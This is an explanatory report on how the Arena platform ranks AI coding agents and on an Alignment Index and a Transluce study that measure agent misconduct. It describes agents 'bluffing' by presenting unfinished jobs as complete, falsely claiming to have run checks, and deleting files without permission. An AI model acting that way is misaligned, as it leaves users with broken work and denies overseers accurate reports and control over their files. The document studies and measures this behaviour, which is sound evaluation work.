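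Two of the signals measured the wrong thing. Arena originally scored steerability only after a user had corrected the agent, so models had more chances to earn credit when they made more mistakes and earned none if they got everything right. Since 30 September it has scored every turn it can assess. The rules for command errors had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with a model judge on 12 October and began counting failures per command. Many models changed position, so a difference between an agent's September and November ranks may reflect the new formula rather than a change in the agent.

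By 6 December, the Agent Arena Index (Arena, 2026) used four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability, and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 1,432 points, and each task cost about $11.57 and took about 24 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked tenth with 1,238 points, at $1.08 per task.

### False reports and the Alignment Index

Users' approval reflects only what they know about an agent's work. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the whole job as complete. If the user doesn't notice, they click "approve" and thank the agent, which improves two of the signals.

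On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for failures like this. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (falsely claiming to have finished the work). Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

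GPT-6.1 Sol was among the highest-scoring models. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth in the preliminary ranking. In December's Agent Arena Index the order was reversed, with Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol tenth. The rankings are two months apart and cover different sets of models, so the exact positions don't mean much. Still, a buyer who wants to give an agent unsupervised access to important files has good reason to look at both.

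Zhang's study, published in August by the research organisation Transluce, gives an outside estimate of how common false reports are. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a team running 500 sessions a month would get about ten seriously misleading reports.

The estimate also came from a model judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a written rubric for each behaviour. The judge applied it to mark whether a session contained the behaviour, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as damage that was hard to undo. The researchers refined the rubrics mainly to avoid false positives, so the judge may have missed some real cases. People would have to read a random sample of the sessions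 it cleared to estimate how many, checking the agents' reports against the commands they ran.
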